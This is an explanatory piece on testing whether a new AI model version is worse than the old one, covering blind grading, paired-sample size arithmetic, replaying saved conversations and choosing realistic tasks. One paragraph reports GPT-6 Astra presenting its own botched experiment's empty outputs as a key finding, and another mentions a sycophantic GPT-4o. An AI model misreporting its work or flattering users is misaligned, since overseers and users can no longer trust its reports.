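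Finally, the people who judge the results should not know which version produced them. The tester can remove names and dates and show the results for each task in random order. Style may still reveal the version, so the tester can also ask the judges to guess which version produced each result. If they are right much more than half the time, their opinion of the new version could be influencing their grades.

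### How many tasks are enough?

Suppose the old version solves 60% of tasks, and the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 57%. If each version gets its own separate sample of n tasks, the standard error of the difference is

√((0.60 × 0.40 + 0.57 × 0.43) / n) = √(0.485 / n)

To be significant at the 5% level, the measured difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors. To pass that threshold four times out of five, the real drop must be larger by another 0.84 standard errors, which makes 2.8 in total. Setting 0.03 equal to 2.8 × √(0.485 / n) and solving for n gives

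n = 2.8² × 0.485 / 0.03² ≈ 4,200

The tester would need 4,200 runs per version, or 8,400 altogether.

Giving both versions the same tasks is far more efficient. On most tasks, both will succeed or both will fail, so only the tasks with different outcomes affect the comparison. Suppose outcomes differ on 10% of tasks, with the new version losing 6.5% and gaining 3.5%. Count each loss as −1, each gain as +1 and every other task as 0. The average is −0.03, and the variance is 0.10 − 0.03², or about 0.10. The number of tasks needed is therefore

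n = 2.8² × 0.10 / 0.03² ≈ 870

That makes 1,740 runs in total. The tester would expect about 57 losses and 30 gains, an imbalance that chance would seldom produce.

The saving depends on how often the two versions disagree:

| Tasks with different outcomes | Paired tasks needed to detect a 3-point drop |
|---|---|
| 5% | 440 |
| 10% | 870 |
| 12% (as from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6) | 1,050 |
| 17.6% (as from o3 to GPT-5) | 1,530 |
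| 48.6% (results on a task are unrelated) | 4,200 |

Some of the disagreement comes from randomness in the runs. If an agent succeeds only half the time on a quarter of the tasks, two runs of the same version will differ on 12.5% of all tasks on average. Running each task several times would therefore reduce the number of tasks needed.

At MarginLab's estimate of $2 to $3 per run, the paired test would cost about $3,500 to $5,200, and the test with separate samples $17,000 to $25,000. Running all five set-ups on 870 tasks would cost roughly $9,000 to $13,000, and more with long sessions. If 20% of outcomes differed, an individual with 200 suitable tasks could reliably detect a drop of about nine points, but not a subtle decline.

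A statistically insignificant difference doesn't prove that the versions are equally good. With 870 tasks, the margin of error is about 2.1 points either way. If the measured drop is 0.5 points, the plausible range runs from a drop of 2.6 to a gain of 1.6, so the tester can reasonably rule out a three-point drop. If the measured drop is 1.5 points, the range runs from a drop of 3.6 to a gain of 0.6, which leaves the dispute unresolved.

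### The trouble with replaying old conversations

Saved conversations are imperfect material for testing long sessions. They contain requests from real users, but those users wrote their later messages in response to the old model.

Suppose a user asked for a script to back up a database. The old version asked which database, and the user answered "Postgres". If the new version instead writes a script that handles every common database, the replayed answer makes little sense, and the model may damage a good script by responding to it. Two messages later, the user complains that line 40 fails, but that line was in the old version's code. The confusion comes from replaying the old messages, not from a fault in the new version.

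The bias can also favour the new version. If the user spent three messages explaining the old version's mistake, the replay gives the new version those explanations whether or not it needed them.

One solution is to freeze the conversation history. The tester keeps the conversation up to a certain message, including the old version's replies, restores the project's files to their state at that point, and has each version write only the next reply. Both versions then receive the same input, which makes blind grading easy. However, this method doesn't show how each version's earlier answers affect its later ones, so it would miss an update that made a model rely more on its own early guesses.

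Simulated users can respond to what each version writes, though not always as a person would. The most realistic method is to randomly assign people to the old or new version, without telling them which, and let them do their own work. A/B tests already do this, but OpenAI's test of the sycophantic GPT-4o relied partly on thumbs-up ratings. A better measure would be whether people finished their work and were still satisfied with the result a week later. This kind of trial is slow and expensive, so a tester might use frozen histories for most of the sample and run a smaller live trial to check that the results agree.

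### Why the choice of tasks matters

Even a large and careful test can give the wrong answer if the tasks don't resemble the work people complained about. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports on six models that attempted tasks from Epoch AI's own work. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks. But when people graded the models' work against the standard for Epoch's employees, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2.

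If Epoch had replaced Fable 5.2 with GPT-6.2 Astra, its staff could have complained of a serious decline even though the index showed almost none. The gap may differ in workplaces where people do different work.

The choice of measure mattered as much. None of the six models fully met the employee standard on any task, so if Epoch had counted only acceptable work, both models would have scored zero and the 17-point gap would have disappeared. The averages are more informative because they give credit for partly meeting the standard. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a score of 65% in the October round meant that a model had met 65% of the listed requirements. They still considered such a task failed, because a person would have had to find and fix the mistakes.

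In one of those mistakes, GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version, ran a pilot experiment on other models with a token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A grader who checked only that the experiment had run and produced a report would have missed the mistake.

A single index can also hide opposite changes in different fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch's overall index, two points above Claude Fable 5.1. Its maths score was a record, but it scored 164 on software engineering, three points below Fable 5.1. If a mathematician and a programmer both switched from Fable 5.1 to GPT-6 Astra, the mathematician might therefore correctly report better results and the programmer worse ones.

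### What users can do alone

Some of the evidence is available only to the companies. A provider can keep old weights after withdrawing them from sale and run them alongside the new ones on the same hardware. It has change logs that connect a fall in quality to a particular hour, and routing records that show which server and model handled each request. It also knows about changes made entirely on its servers, such as a new system prompt in a chat app. An outsider can show that a service has changed but, as Chishti and colleagues acknowledge, usually can't tell whether the cause was the weights, a safety policy or the serving stack.

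Developers have more control than people who use a chat app. They can pin a snapshot for as long as the provider offers it, keep the old version of a harness that runs on their own computer, and test an update before adopting it. Chishti and colleagues suggest writing down separate requirements for each kind of risk. For example, a developer might require that more than 95% of database programs pass their tests, that all structured output be in the right format, and that no program contain a known security fault. If an update fails any requirement, the developer reviews it before switching.

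Such rules are reliable only with enough runs. A model that breaks the required format 10% of the time still has a 59% chance of following it in five runs out of five. Chishti and colleagues set their thresholds by intuition and list the number of runs required as an open question.

People who can't pin a version can prepare for the next update by saving a random selection of their requests, along with the replies, dates and settings. After the update, they can send the same requests in new chats, mix the old and new replies, and ask a colleague to judge them without knowing which is which. They need to save the replies before they suspect a decline, because once they suspect one, they will be tempted to choose the best old replies.

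Every (2026), a media and software company, is building a personal benchmark for each of its employees from the corrections they already give to AI. This makes the tests relevant to each person's work but biases them in favor of new versions. People correct a model when it gets something wrong, so a benchmark built only from corrections contains only tasks that the old version failed, and almost any new version will seem better on it. To detect a decline, the benchmark must also include tasks that the old version did well.
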